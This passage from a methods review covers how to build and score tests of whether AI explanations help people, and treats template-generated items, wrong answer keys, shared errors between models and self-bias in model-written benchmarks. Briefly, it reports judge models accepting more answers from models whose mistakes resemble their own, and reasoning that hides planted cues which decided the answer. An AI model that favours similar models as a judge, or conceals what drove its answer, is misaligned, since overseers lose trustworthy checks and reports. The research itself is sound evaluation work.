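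So far, only language models have taken this test. They predicted the effects of the edits no better with three tools that read a model's internal activations than with the conversation alone. The items would also suit human recipients, since each consists of a real conversation, a specific edit and a yes/no question. However, CHIVE selects surprising behaviour, which would affect what the scores mean. People would probably do worse on its items than on a random sample of conversations, so an explanation would have more room to improve their scores.

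## Generating items for a new domain from templates

A variant keeps most of the case it came from. To test whether people can apply what they learned about one subject to another, researchers need *new-domain items*, which have new subject matter but require the same skill or rule. If a language model writes these items freely, researchers don't know whether the rule applies to them. With the template method, the researcher fixes the structure that determines the answer and leaves *slots* for a language model to fill. The researcher also reserves some content for the test, so that recipients don't see it while they learn from the explanations.

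### One rule, four cases

Suppose an AI system advises people on the results of medical screening and explains its advice with the rule that a single alarm is probably false if the problem is rare in the group tested. Such a group has so many more healthy people than ill people that most of the alarms are false.

A template for this rule needs slots for the group, the problem and three numbers. Let p be the share of the group with the problem, h the share of real problems that set off the alarm, and f the share of problem-free cases that set it off. Each item describes a randomly chosen member of the group whose test has raised an alarm. Recipients decide whether the alarm is more likely to be real or false. The key is "false" whenever

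p × h < (1 − p) × f.

| Item | Case | p | h | f | Alarms per 10,000 tests | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Hospital test for a disease, adults without symptoms | 1% | 90% | 10% | 90 real, 990 false | False |
| Near shift | Same hospital, another disease | 2% | 90% | 5% | 180 real, 490 false | False |
| Far shift | Factory camera that looks for cracked bottles | 0.5% | 90% | 2% | 45 real, 199 false | False |
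| Outside the rule | Same camera, bottles from crates that fell off a forklift | 40% | 90% | 2% | 3,600 real, 120 false | Real |

The last item is necessary because someone who has only learned to distrust alarms would get the first three right. Cracks are common among the dropped bottles, so the rule no longer applies, but the formula still gives the key. A full test would also need hospital items with the key "real", because otherwise participants might learn that hospital alarms are always false.

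The language model can spoil such an item without changing the numbers. If it makes the hospital case livelier by adding that the patient came in with chest pain, the patient no longer belongs to the group without symptoms, so the 1% figure doesn't apply and the answer key may be wrong.

### Reserved content in ALMANACS

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su et al., 2023) uses templates for a large simulation test. Each template is a short scenario with five slots and a yes/no question. In one, a doctor can save either a group of patients or a single individual. The slots hold the number of patients, the kind of group, the individual, and a possible consequence of each choice. With 15 values per slot, one template can produce 15⁵ = 759,375 different questions.

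GPT-4 wrote 6,812 templates on twelve topics, including moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and requests for misinformation. Mills and colleagues chose questions without objective answers. If a model is usually right about calculus, a good calculus lesson helps people predict its answers without teaching them anything about the model. The answer key in this test is therefore the probability that the explained model assigns to "yes".

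They first drew 32 questions from each template and dropped the template if the model's answers hardly varied, meaning that its probabilities for two questions differed by less than 0.1 on average. Then they trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical predictor, on numerical representations of the questions' meaning, and for each topic kept the 15 templates on which it did worst. Each of these templates supplied 500 training questions and 50 test questions. The training questions use only some of the values for each slot, while the test questions include new combinations of those values as well as values that never occur in training.

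Mills and colleagues selected templates separately for each of the two models they wanted to explain, Flan-Alpaca with 3 billion parameters and Vicuna with 7 billion, so a difference between the models' scores may come from the questions. The selected scenarios are also unusually unpredictable. This is fine for a stress test, but the results would understate how well people can predict a model in general.

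In the main experiment, GPT-4 made the predictions instead of people. For each test question, it saw the ten most similar training questions from the same template, with the explained model's answers to them. In the explanation conditions, it also saw an explanation for each of the ten, but never one for the test question. The experiment was therefore a carry-over test of the kind described in the first section.

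Mills and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation: a similar question that the model had answered differently, the model's own written justification, and two lists of influential words, each calculated differently. None of them reliably made GPT-4's predictions more accurate than they were without explanations. For Flan-Alpaca, the predictions were off by 15 percentage points on average without explanations and by 14 with each kind. For Vicuna, they were off by 12 points without explanations and by 12 or 13 with them.

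### Why the explanations did not help

One possible reason is that GPT-4 could not use explanations at all. To check this, Mills and colleagues replaced the explained model with an artificial one whose workings they knew. The artificial model scores each slot value, adds up the five scores using fixed weights and converts the sum into a probability of "yes". They gave GPT-4 true explanations of this model, including a vague one that ranked the slots by importance and named the most extreme values in each, and a precise one that listed the weights and the scores of all values from the training questions.

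The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero for perfect predictions. It fell from 0.54 without an explanation to 0.30 with the vague explanation and 0.16 with the precise one. So GPT-4 could apply a true explanation to slot values it had not seen before.

GPT-4 used the precise explanation imperfectly. In one published example, it sensibly estimates the score of an unseen value but then makes a sign error and answers 0.775, where its own figures give about 0.24. The artificial model is also unusually easy to explain, because each slot has a separate effect on the answer. The check shows that GPT-4 can use at least some explanations, but not that it would have noticed a subtler one that was still useful.

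The control condition was also hard to improve on, because ten answered questions from the same template already give a lot of information about how a model will answer the eleventh. Many of the explanations added little to that. The lists of influential words often contained words such as "would" and "choose", and the written justifications discussed the specific case rather than what would change the answer.

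The small size of the explained models is probably not the reason. In the study of real neighbours by Mayne and colleagues, even the explanations of Qwen 3 0.6B, which is smaller than either of these models, raised prediction accuracy from 65.7% to 69.5%. But the predictors in that study worked from a single explained case, so the explanation could help them more.

A predictor that is itself a language model may also have little need for explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the labels a text classifier would assign. The classifier got half of the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true label would score 50%. Given only the task description and the label names, the predictors scored above 70% on several datasets, which means they shared many of the classifier's errors. Explanations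 changed their predictions only slightly. Questions without a true answer, like those in ALMANACS, prevent predictors from simply solving the task. GPT-4 could still rely on what it had learned about how language models tend to answer, and its reasoning in three published examples never refers to the explanations.

Mills and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison with people. Ten annotators, who each worked for 40 hours, made predictions for 375 questions from five topics with the same ten examples. Averaged over the topics, the 95% interval for every kind of explanation overlapped the control's. This is a strict criterion, because two such intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. For hiring decisions, written justifications and influential words helped the annotators but not GPT-4. So a null result with a model as predictor is weak evidence that people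 would learn nothing from the explanations.

### Measuring the distance

In a template, researchers can count how many slots contain unseen values and calculate how much of the text can change. Slots account for 27% of the words in an average ALMANACS question, ranging from 17% for misinformation to 39% for questions about a model's awareness of its own situation. The remaining words are the same in every question from a template. GPT-4 also always saw training questions from the same template as the test question. By the standard of the bottle example, this is a near shift, with new phrases in a familiar scenario. To test a far shift, Mills and colleagues would have had to hold out whole templates or topics for testing.

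In an appendix, Mills and colleagues also measured the effect of the shift by comparing the logistic regression's performance on the test questions with its performance on 50 training questions per template that they had set aside. It did significantly worse on the test questions, though they show the drop only in a chart and give no number. The average probability of "yes" and the variety of the answers hardly changed, so the shift made the answers harder to predict without making them more one-sided.

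Some of that drop may come from how they chose the templates. They kept the ones on which the same kind of regression did worst, probably judging by its results on the test questions. Some templates will have looked hard only because their 50 test questions happened to be hard for the regression, which would do better on almost any other set. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the shift with a predictor they didn't use for selection, or on fresh questions.

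Software can also score how similar two texts are in meaning, as Mills and colleagues did to find the ten most similar training questions. But these scores can miss differences in reasoning. The two factory items in the table above would score as almost identical, yet they have opposite correct answers. The hospital and factory items would score as very different, although they use the same rule. It is better to report two distances, one for subject and wording and one for reasoning, such as whether the rule's condition still holds.

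### Stories from a causal graph

The slots in ALMANACS have no fixed relation to the answer. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) instead bases its slots on a causal graph, a diagram of which facts in a story influence which others. Its benchmark, BigToM, tests *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In the graph, a character's perceptions determine her beliefs, and her beliefs and desires together determine her actions.

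The researchers first draw this graph. GPT-4 then writes one sentence for every part of it. In one story, Noor is a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. GPT-4 also writes a sentence in which Noor sees the swap and another in which she doesn't. A program then combines the sentences into items. The correct answer is that Noor believes the pitcher contains almond milk if she sees the swap, and oat milk if she doesn't. Gandhi and colleagues made 5,000 items from 200 such stories and 25 ways of combining the sentences.

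A researcher testing explanations could use the same design to present one story in several conditions. The conditions would differ by a single sentence, and that sentence would also determine the correct answer.

Two hundred participants rated the items on how easy they were to understand, whether the question and answers made sense, and whether the answer was unambiguous. On average, BigToM items scored 1.15 points higher than items crowd workers had written for an earlier benchmark, and 0.26 points higher than items written by researchers (95% interval 0.18 to 0.35). This is good evidence that GPT-4 could write clear items, but participants rated only the simplest type, in which the story says whether the character saw the change.

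The expected answers are less reliable for harder types of item. In some items, the story doesn't say whether the character noticed the change, so the reader has to infer her belief from what she does next. Only 20 people took this part of the study, and they gave the expected answer 82% of the time when the character knew about the change and 72% when she did not. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable uncertainty about what the character had learned. If so, some of the answers marked wrong came from sound reasoning.

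A story's content can conflict with the structure it is meant to follow, as in a published item about a teacher called Azola. Azola believes that a package on her doorstep contains a book. The wind blows it away, and a neighbour puts a different package there, with a scarf inside. At the end, Azola retrieves the original package with the book. According to the answer key, she believes that "the package" contains a scarf. That follows from the graph, because her action is meant to reveal that she knows about the swap. But "the package" most naturally means the one she has just retrieved, which she knows contains the book.

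Gandhi and colleagues put common-sense errors at about 3% of the items. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) uses results from a version of the benchmark that was corrected after an earlier evaluation found errors. One bad sentence can spoil many items, because each story supplies 25. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the same problem in other benchmarks, where mistakes in the source data reappear in many generated variants because everyone treats the original answer key as correct.

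Even error-free items may require little new reasoning. Gandhi and colleagues note that their items have similar sentence structures. They counted GPT-4 as successful only if it answered both versions of a story correctly. Its success rate on the hardest type rose from 40% to 65% when it was given one worked example that included the reasoning. They warn that copying the example's pattern of reasoning is enough for most of the items. People given an explanation that contains a worked example could do the same, and would then improve on new stories about oysters or ovens but still fail on a problem with a different structure. Items from one template also provide less evidence than the same number of independent items.

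### A manipulation that people did not see

The same group adapted the method to moral dilemmas in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024). The resulting set, OffTheRails, has 50 scenarios in eight versions each. The versions differ in whether the harm is a means to a good outcome or a side effect, whether it is avoidable or would happen anyway, and whether the main character causes it or fails to prevent it.

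In one scenario, an architect named Noor can renovate a park, which would close it to residents for a while. The park stays open if she does nothing in the avoidable version, but in the unavoidable version the city has ordered construction anyway. The program turns her action into an omission by giving the project to a colleague, whom Noor does not stop.

One hundred participants judged ten of the scenarios in all eight versions, with 20 ratings per item. They rated how permissible the character's behaviour was and whether the character intended the harm. These ratings show whether participants responded to the differences the researchers had built in, but not whether anyone was right, because moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers.

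| Contrast | Expected difference in permissibility | Observed difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | Negative | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) |
| Avoidable minus unavoidable | Negative | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) |
| Causing minus failing to prevent | Negative | +0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) |

The first two contrasts had the expected effects, but these were weak. Fränken and colleagues report no credible effect for the third, but its interval excludes zero. Participants found it slightly more permissible to cause the harm than to let it happen, although earlier research on omissions had led the researchers to expect the opposite. There was no clear difference in judgments of intention.

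The wording may explain this. The graph only changes acting to not acting, but the finished story also adds a second person who does the harm. Letting a colleague go ahead may feel different from failing to stop a runaway trolley, the standard case in this research. Fränken and colleagues also suspect that the avoidable versions were weaker because readers assumed somebody else would renovate the park if Noor did not.

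GPT-4 also could not reliably keep means and side effects apart when it wrote both versions of a scenario at once, so the researchers had it write the versions separately and supervised that step. In a transfer test, a label such as "far shift" or "outside the rule" therefore describes only the researcher's intention until people have read the items.

### Generators since 2025

Newer generators address some of these problems with a fuller specification. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) adds equations to the causal graph. When a researcher changes one fact, a program recalculates every fact that depends on it before a language model writes the text. In the data on job applicants, for example, gender affects an applicant's quality rating only through factors such as education and work experience, so changing the gender can change those too. A similar link between age and menopause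 could have prevented the impossible patient from the previous section. However, several facts may change together, so a researcher can't attribute the effect to one of them.

Toker and colleagues also tackled repetition. They removed the randomness from GPT-4o's writing so that an original and its variant would differ only through the intended change, but this made the texts generic and very similar. To bring variety back, they also gave GPT-4o a short profile of the fictional author and an outline of a narrative for each text. In two of the three datasets, the outlines came from real forum posts or personal statements. The 990 profiles and 1,235 outlines for job applicants allow about 1.2 million texts for the same set of facts. An original and its variant share the same profile and outline, so they tell the same story. Human annotators found the texts coherent and fluent and confirmed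 that GPT-4o had expressed the specified facts. This method varies only the surface of the texts, because the reasoning stays the same however many profiles there are.

*The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) describes a system that generates exam items for educational standards and uses a language model to judge them and suggest improvements. The faults the system records include factual errors, implausible wrong options and items of the wrong difficulty. A template with a correct causal graph can still produce any of these faults, so adding a judge makes sense as long as its verdicts are sound.

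A fuller specification can still give the wrong answer key for a correctness test. In Toker and colleagues' medical data, the disease comes first in the graph and determines the symptoms. If a researcher removes a symptom from a patient's report, the recorded disease stays the same, because symptoms don't cause diseases. Toker and colleagues study how models respond to such changes, and for that purpose the true disease doesn't matter. But if people had to name the disease, someone who sensibly changed their diagnosis after reading the new report would be marked wrong. For that test, the researcher should change the disease and let the program generate the symptoms.

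## Errors shared by the item generator and the explainer

Cargo, the tool that installs software libraries for the programming language Rust, lets programmers write requirements such as ">1" for a library's version. In Cargo, ">1" means 2.0.0 or later, so version 1.0.5 doesn't meet this requirement, though it is natural to assume that it does. *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) tested six leading language models on 27 questions that depend on this rule. All six got about 60% right, barely more than the 56% they would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

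Suppose a researcher uses such questions to test whether an AI system's explanations help programmers. One model writes the questions and answer keys, and another writes the explanations. If both models make the same mistake about the rule, programmers who trust the explanations gain marks and those who know the rule lose them.

Even when the answer keys are correct, the item generator and the explainer may still be dependent in other ways. The generator may write very few questions about ">1", so the test misses the cases where the explainer fails. Or the explainer's developers may have trained it on questions from the same generator, so its explanations work for that generator's usual questions but not for others.

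Experiments on these problems have used language models as test-takers instead of people. These experiments show how often models share errors, but the effect on people's scores also depends on how much people rely on the explanations.

### How wrong keys distort the gain

Take a correctness test with two possible answers per item. Let e be the share of items with a wrong key, and s the chance that a recipient gives the keyed answer on such an item. Let c be recipients' accuracy on the items with correct keys. Then

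measured accuracy = (1 − e) × c + e × s.

Where the key is wrong, the other answer is the true one, so recipients are really right with probability 1 − s:

true accuracy = (1 − e) × c + e × (1 − s).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

bias in accuracy = e(2s − 1).

If recipients guess on these items, s is 0.5 and the bias is zero, because undeserved marks and lost marks cancel. Now let s₁ be the value of s for recipients with explanations and s₀ the value for those without. The explanation gain is a difference between two accuracies, so its bias is the difference between their biases:

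bias in gain = e(2s₁ − 1) − e(2s₀ − 1) = 2e(s₁ − s₀).

For example, a test might have 100 items, ten of them with wrong keys (e = 0.10). People without explanations guess on those ten items (s₀ = 0.5), so they get marks for five and are actually right on the other five. The explanations support the wrong answer on all ten, and everyone who sees them follows them (s₁ = 1), so they get ten marks but are never right. The bias is 2 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.10, which means the measured gain is ten points too high. If the explanations make no difference on the other 90 items, they appear to raise accuracy by five points but actually lower it by five.

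Wrong keys can also make explanations look worse than they are. Suppose a different explainer gets the same ten items right, and people follow it on eight of them. Then s₁ is 0.2, and the bias is 2 × 0.10 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.06, or minus six points. The wrong keys therefore give the explainer that shares the generator's mistakes an undeserved 16-point advantage over this one.

The bias also depends on what people already believe. If the wrong key is a popular misconception, most people will give it even without seeing an explanation, so s₀ is close to s₁ and the gain is roughly correct, although accuracy is too high in both groups. With more than two options, a recipient can also choose an answer that is neither the keyed one nor the true one. The bias in accuracy is then e(s − t), where t is the chance of giving the true answer.

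Simulation tests avoid this bias because their answer key is the explained model's actual output. They can still miss cases where the explanations mislead people.

### Models that sit their own exams

*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) is relevant to how often a model's wrong answer keys coincide with its later mistakes. Seven language models wrote multiple-choice tests in mathematics and language understanding, and every model then took every test. To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. A model's *self-bias* is this relative score on its own test minus its relative score on an established human-written test.

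The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test where the average model scores 70%, a self-bias of 0.103 corresponds to about seven points. One model with a self-bias of 0.39 raises the mathematics average considerably, and the other six average a little under 0.06.

The figures for single models are also doubtful because some models may have seen the human-written tests in training. A statistical check suggested that two of the seven had seen the mathematics test and four had seen the language test. This would have raised their scores on those tests, making their self-bias look smaller and that of the other models look larger. These distortions cancel in the average because the seven models also served as the reference group.

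Yuan and colleagues then estimated how much wrong answer keys, topic choice and writing style each contribute to the self-bias.

| Source of self-bias | Test used to measure it | Mathematics | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | Human-written questions with the model's own answers as keys | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Topics | The model's questions, with new wording and keys from o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
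| Style | Human-written questions reworded by the model, with the original keys | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong answer keys reportedly contribute 67% of the self-bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These percentages are shares of the sum of the three parts, which exceeds the total self-bias in both subjects, so the parts must overlap. The estimate for wrong keys also comes from human-written questions. Models may make fewer errors on questions they wrote themselves, in which case wrong keys would matter less on model-written tests than the table suggests.

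Human annotators should have estimated the part due to topics, but this would have been too much work, so OpenAI's o3-mini replaced them. Where o3-mini makes the same mistake as the tested model, the effect of a wrong key is counted as an effect of the topic. Still, the part due to wrong keys is probably the largest. In mathematics it is about four times as large as the part due to topics, and in language understanding it is about seven times as large.

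A model graded against its own answer key is rewarded for consistency, even if the key is wrong. Yuan and colleagues prove that a group of models cannot score lower on average with their own keys than with keys from a randomly chosen member of the group. Suppose one model answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time and another 50% of the time. Whichever answer is correct, the first agrees with its own earlier answer with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and the second with probability 0.50, so the average score with their own keys is 0.66. With keys from either model at random, the average is 0.58.

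Their remedy is to use several generators. The models merge their lists of topics, reword each other's questions, and reconsider their answer keys after seeing the other models' answers. A program then pools the tests and gives more weight to those whose results agree with the pooled results. Across three subjects and two methods of generation, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and the human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

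Most of the improvement came from pooling. In mathematics, the three steps that change individual items lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Simple pooling then reduced it to 0.022, and the weights reduced it further to 0.014. Adding generators also helps. With simple pooling, self-bias was 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven.

The accuracy of the keys themselves, as judged by o3-mini, rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so about one in nine was still wrong. Pooling mostly spreads the wrong keys over several generators, so that no model benefits much from its own errors. This may be enough to rank models fairly, but a researcher measuring the size of an explanation gain still has a key error rate of e ≈ 0.11 in the formula. Measuring self-bias also would not reveal a mistake that all the models share, because such a mistake raises all their scores and barely changes the differences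 between them.

### Mistakes that different models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

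Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In an extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them.

In one study, using a model's answers as the key for other models inflated the accuracy of those weaker than the key model, especially those from the same company, because shared mistakes counted as correct. Stronger models lost marks wherever they were right and the key was wrong. A researcher who has the best available model write the keys and tests explanations from a smaller one is likely to see inflated results.

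On an item with two options, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. What matters there is whether they go wrong on the same items. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure, CAPA, that covers this case as well:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the real ones would agree. CAPA is 0 if the real models agree no more often than that and 1 if they always agree. The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, but with two options and definite answers, CAPA is easy to compute by hand. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. If the real models agree on 91%, CAPA is (0.91 − 0.82) /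 (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Suppose the generator's answer keys and the explainer are each right 90% of the time. People who see explanations always follow them, and people who don't see them guess, with 50% accuracy. The true gain in accuracy from explanations is then 90 − 50 = 40 percentage points.

| CAPA for generator and explainer | How often the explainer is wrong where the key is wrong | Measured gain | Bias |
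|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 32 points | −8 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 41 points | +1 |
| 1 | 100% | 50 points | +10 |

Replacing a generator that shares the explainer's errors with an unrelated one turns an overestimate into an underestimate. At some intermediate level of shared error the two biases cancel, but a researcher cannot identify that level without knowing which answer keys are wrong. A second generator is useful mainly because its disagreements with the first show which answer keys to check.

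A second generator would reveal one mistake in Chen and Liu's results but probably not another. Python's packaging rules treat version 2 as 2.0, so it satisfies the requirement `==2.0.*`. GPT-5.1 was wrong on all 26 questions about this and a related rule, while Claude Opus was right on all 26, so their answer keys would have differed on every question. On Cargo's ">1", the models from all three companies did equally badly, so they would often have agreed on the wrong answer.

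Agreement of the ">1" kind may become more common. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Both this study and Kim and colleagues' study used models from early 2025 or before. Current models make fewer mistakes on such questions, which lowers e, but the remaining mistakes may be more alike, which raises s₁. The bias depends on both, so it could have risen or fallen.

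Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges accepted more answers from models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after a correction for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Qwen2.5 7B was right less often on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%). A model that makes similar mistakes can therefore be a poor choice for checking doubtful answer keys, even if it comes from another company.

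### Cases the generator leaves out

Missing cases can distort the gain even if every key is correct. Let m be the share of cases in real use on which the explanations work badly, and m′ the share of such cases in the test. Let g be the gain on the other cases and b the gain on the bad ones, which may be negative. The true gain is (1 − m)g + mb, and the test measures (1 − m′)g + m′b. The bias is therefore

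(m − m′)(g − b).

Suppose explanations raise people's scores by 12 points on 70% of real cases and lower them by 10 points on the other 30%. The average gain on real cases is then 5.4 points. If the cases where explanations lower scores make up only 10% of the test, the measured gain is 9.8 points. Checking the answer keys would not reveal this error, because the keys are correct.

*Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-Generated Translation Benchmarks* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) shows that a test written by a model can favour that model even without an answer key. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, from prompts that fixed the topic, length and style. All three models then translated all the texts into English. A separate scoring program, MetricX, rated each translation against its source text, and these ratings determined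 the models' ranking.

Each model ranked better on its own texts than on the other models' texts, by an average of 0.09 to 0.24 places. Wrong answer keys cannot explain this, so something about the texts must have given an advantage to the model that wrote them.

Xu and colleagues suspected that the models avoid writing what they cannot translate, so they compared texts that a model wrote alone with texts that it wrote together with an English translation. The texts written with a translation were easier to translate. For Gemini and Bemba, MetricX's error score fell from 8.5 to 2.7, though for Claude it fell only from 4.1 to 3.9. A generator that has to supply an item and its answer key in one step may likewise stick to items it finds easy to answer. It seems safer to ask for the item alone and get the answer key in another way.

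Repetition is another possible cause of self-bias. Each model's texts in Bemba and Aymara resembled one another, even on different topics, and 22% of Gemini's contained long runs of repeated phrases. Among the most varied texts, self-bias was clearly lower for Gemini and somewhat lower for Claude, but almost the same for GPT-4.1. The models also scored the translations in that comparison, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the texts.

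When the models wrote English texts for translation into other languages and MetricX scored the translations, two of the three no longer did better on their own texts, though Claude still did slightly better on its own. This is encouraging for tests of explanations in English on common subjects. But a transfer test is supposed to cover unfamiliar subjects, and a generator that knows little about a subject may write repetitive items, as these models wrote repetitive texts in Bemba.

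Simulation tests have the same problem. The CHIVE system edits prompts and measures how the model's behaviour changes, so its answer keys are valid whichever model proposes the edits. But Karvonen and colleagues note that a more capable model can find more interesting behaviours and explore more possible causes. A weaker model would therefore produce a narrower set of items.

Models can write items that they answer incorrectly themselves. Chen and Liu asked Claude, GPT and Gemini for difficult questions about software versions and ignored the answers the models supplied. Six models scored between 93% and 99% on questions from the official test suites but did much worse on most of the generated ones, and Gemini answered only 70% of its own questions correctly. Asking for difficult cases can therefore improve coverage, as long as the answer key does not come from the generator.

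### Keys from outside the models

Chen and Liu used software to produce the answer keys for *SemVerBench*, which has 240 questions about three package managers. Three quarters of the questions came from the language models and the rest from official test suites. Two independently written programs answered every question, and Chen and Liu kept only the questions on which the programs agreed. Because the keys didn't come from a language model, any advantage that a model has on its own questions must come from their content or wording.

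Five of the six models scored 3 to 10 points higher on questions from their own company's model than on those from the other two companies, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The sixth, Gemini, scored 14 points lower on its own questions, which was significant (p = 0.02).

Chen and Liu find no significant favouritism, but with only 60 questions from each model's own company, their test could easily miss a true advantage of ten points. The comparison also mixes favouritism with difficulty. If Gemini wrote the hardest questions, it would score lower on its own questions, and the other models would seem to do relatively well on theirs because the questions used for comparison included Gemini's. Dividing by the scores of reference models, as Yuan and colleagues did, would have removed this effect.

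*MENTALBENCH* (2026) gives clearer evidence, from 24,750 invented psychiatric cases. Its developers worked with experts to encode the diagnostic criteria for 23 disorders in a knowledge graph, a network of disorders, symptoms and rules. They drew each patient's symptoms and correct diagnosis from the graph before a GPT, Gemini or Qwen model turned this information into a doctor's summary or an account in the patient's own words. They then compared three models on the cases worded by GPT, by Gemini and by Qwen.

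| Tested model | Cases written by GPT | Cases written by Gemini | Cases written by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 35.5% | 36.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.2% | 43.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 58.6% | 59.7% | 58.1% |

Gemini's cases were slightly easier for all three models, by similar amounts. After accounting for this, no model did noticeably better on its own cases.

The studies that found self-bias and those that did not left different decisions to the models.

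| Study | Source of the key | Who chose the content | Advantage on own items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | The generator | The generator | Yes, mostly from wrong keys |
| Xu and colleagues, with MetricX | No key, separate scoring program | The generator, within given topics | Yes in four less common languages, little or none in English |
| Chen and Liu | Two programs | The generator, within given topics | None significant, but few items |
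| *MENTALBENCH* | Knowledge graph | Knowledge graph | None visible |

This pattern fits the split by Yuan and colleagues. If the generator doesn't supply the answer key, the largest source of self-bias disappears. If the content is also fixed, as in *MENTALBENCH*, only the style remains, and Yuan and colleagues also found that its effect was small. But the four studies also differ in subject, models and measures, so the source of the key is a plausible but unproven explanation. An experiment could settle this by scoring the same generated items twice, once with the generator's keys and once with independent ones.

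The risk of shared errors favours testing explanations with tasks whose answers can come from a program, a formula or a record. Answer keys from these sources do not improve the explainer. If its explanations lead programmers to wrongly accept version 1.0.5 for ">1", the programmers' scores will fall, as they should.

### Training on generated items

Developers can also use generated items to train an explainer. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that helps another language model, the *simulator*, predict the trained model's answer to an altered question. They did this separately for two kinds of alteration.

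One kind of altered question leaves out a cue planted in the original, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If the cue decided the answer, good reasoning should make that clear. Six cues were used in training, and six others only in tests. For the other kind, a language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least". Hase and Potts kept only the questions on which the explained model and the simulator disagreed, so that the simulator could not succeed by giving its own answer.

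Whenever the reasoning led the simulator to a wrong prediction, the explained model rewrote the reasoning up to ten times, stopping when the prediction was right. Training then made the model more likely to produce the successful version and less likely to produce the original.

On planted cues, the training raised a score that combines detected cues and false alarms by about 35 points. In one dataset, the simulator detected 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer before training and 87% afterward, with fewer than 3% false alarms. On the questions written by a language model, predictions became only about two points more accurate.

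Better explanations account for only part of those two points. Hase and Potts also used a simulator that saw the model's original answer but not its reasoning. The difference between the two simulators is the explanation gain when a language model reads the explanation. It rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points for questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and from 1.5 to 3 points for one set of ethical questions. On another set of ethical questions and on legal ones, predictions improved because the model's answers became easier to predict, not because its reasoning became more informative.

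The benefit carried over to the six unseen cues, but all twelve cues were in favour of an answer. When Hase and Potts tried cues against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect, the benefit almost vanished. For the largest Qwen3 model they tested, the score rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer and only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. They also saw no transfer between planted cues and the questions written by a language model.

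Training added 38 points on one kind of cue and 4 on the other. A test needs the untrained explainer for comparison because someone who saw only the final scores, 72% and 57%, might wrongly conclude that most of the improvement had survived the shift.

Keeping the test items out of training, as Shu and colleagues did with HD-RL, is therefore not enough to show that explanations transfer. The test should also contain kinds of change that the training did not. A new model given the old prompt might well produce the same kinds of change as before.

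More varied training items may lead to wider transfer. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's experiments to train models to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The models improved on behaviours left out of the training, on prompts from a different source, and on questions with planted hints, which the training had not included. This may be because CHIVE's edits to real conversations are far more diverse than six cues.

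They also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, with weaker and mixed results. A model can thus learn to predict the effect of an edit without learning to write better explanations. Recipients in a transfer test have only the explanation to rely on, so good yes/no predictions by the explainer can't replace testing its explanations on recipients.

Karvonen and colleagues have published their training and evaluation items, so developers may train later explainers on them, perhaps without noticing. Researchers who use published items for a test should find out whether the explainer's training data could have included them. If the developer does not disclose that data, the researchers can choose a model released before the items and write their own generator prompt, asking for kinds of change that the published sets lack. Keeping the prompt private until the experiment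 is over prevents anyone from training on it before then.

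## Cues that give away the correct answer

A *give-away cue* is wording that reveals an item's correct answer. It lets people answer correctly without the intended reasoning, and sometimes without reading the case, so the item can fail to measure that reasoning even when its answer key is correct.

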